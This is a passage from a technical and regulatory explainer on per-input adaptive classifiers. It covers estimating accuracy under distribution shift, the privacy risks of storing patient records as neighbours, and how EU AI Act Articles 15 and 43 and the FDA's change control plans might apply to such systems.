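disagreement rate × (share corrected − share spoiled)

which in the example is 0.04 × (0.65 − 0.225) = 0.017. With 100 labelled disagreements, the standard error is about 0.33 points. Reaching the same precision by labelling inputs at random would take about 3,100 labels, most of them on inputs where the models agree and the label says nothing about the difference.

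Overall accuracy is harder to estimate. One method uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of the static model's predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 80% of the labelled inputs, the threshold is the value that 80% of its confidences exceed. If 71% exceed it the following month, the estimated accuracy is 71%. The builder can then add the gain measured on the disagreements to estimate the adapted model's accuracy.

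Estimating accuracy from a classifier's confidence assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same, but distribution shift can change it. Jhawar and Wang describe two situations with identical inputs but different labels, which shows that no rule based only on unlabelled inputs can work in every case. A builder can test the estimate on known shifts, but should still regularly label a small random sample. With 400 labels and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about two percentage points.

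Unlabelled measurements are better suited to raising an alarm. If a service handles 1,000 inputs a day and the models normally disagree on 4% of them, a rise to 6% is about three standard errors and worth investigating. A sudden increase in the distance to neighbours or more frequent use of the static model is also worth investigating.

### When neighbours are personal records

A hospital's reference store may consist of patients' scans and diagnoses. Showing a doctor the neighbours behind a prediction can help explain it, but also reveals other patients' records. The predictions can reveal information too. In the worked example with three neighbours, the adapted model gives the test input a 0.57 probability of class 1. If the store lacked the neighbour at (1.1, 1.2) and the system trained on only the other two, the probability would be 0.46. Someone who knows a patient's measurements could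 therefore send a similar input and learn from the prediction whether the patient is in the store, and perhaps the diagnosis.

One record has much less influence among 50 neighbours, but a repeatable system adds no noise to hide that influence. Returning only the class, or a rounded probability, removes most of this information, although a near tie can still reveal it. Adding random noise to each update can provide differential privacy, a formal limit on what anyone can learn about one record. With so few neighbours, however, the noise needed for a strong limit may cancel the gain from adaptation.

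Deleting a person's record is simpler than with a static model, which would have to be retrained. Once the record is deleted from the store, later predictions do not use it, unless the original weights were also trained on it. Earlier predictions that used the record can no longer be reproduced exactly. The log is sensitive because it shows which patients' records resembled each input. It therefore needs its own access controls and deletion dates.

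### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in biometric identification or as part of medical devices. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, security measures must address data poisoning and adversarial examples. A backup plan is one way to achieve robustness, and a static model could serve as the backup.

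These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the full text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product law. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Adding per-input adaptation to an existing classifier could well count as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

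The amendments can narrow the effect of Article 15 without changing the article. A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission can also limit some requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

Article 15 adds a rule for systems that "continue to learn" after they enter use. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A system that fills its store with its own labelled predictions clearly carries this risk. It is less clear whether the rule covers a system with a fixed store and a full reset. Such a system trains on every input, so it arguably continues to learn. But it keeps nothing from one input to the next, so its outputs can't feed back through its weights or store.

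The answer also matters for Article 43(4), which requires a new conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider can prepare for either answer by using the original documentation to describe the adaptation procedure, its limits and the rules for updating the store.

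It is similarly unclear whether the wording on data poisoning covers a reference store, because that wording refers to attacks on the "training data set". The store fits that description if it is the original training set. If it is a separate collection, the system still trains on it, so a cautious provider would protect it in the same way. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must issue guidance and a template for plans to monitor systems in use.

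### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan and the manufacturer follows it, those changes need no further submission. FDA staff said in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that such plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

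The FDA's current guidance on these plans dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. The December 2024 version covers changes that software makes automatically, including changes specific to a hospital or patient, and suggests setting limits on them. Under that version, the manufacturer should compare each modified version of the device with both the original and the previous version. If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not make the change. Manufacturers should check these details against the current text.

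The guidance doesn't settle whether a temporary weight update counts as a change to the device. On one reading, the authorised device is the function F, including its adaptation step, so processing an image is ordinary use and only a change to the store, the settings or the original weights modifies the device. A plan could cover regular additions to the store, with each new version released only if it passes the acceptance test. On the other reading, the software modifies its model automatically for every patient, which resembles the automatic and local changes the guidance describes.

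The second reading implies comparing each adapted model with the original on general test data, which makes little sense for this kind of system. Layers adapted to single images can raise accuracy on those images but do much worse than the original on the whole test set, as in the digit experiment of Hübotter and colleagues. The comparison would therefore reject most of the updates that make the system more accurate. Existing rules on device identifiers also favour the first reading, since a new version of a device can require a new identifier, and issuing one for every scan would be unworkable.

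There was little precedent when the FDA issued the 2024 guidance. That November, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported, although it had authorised change control plans for other devices. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with it before they apply. A manufacturer planning per-input adaptation should use that discussion to ask whether the FDA regards each temporary update as part of the device's operation or as a change to the device.
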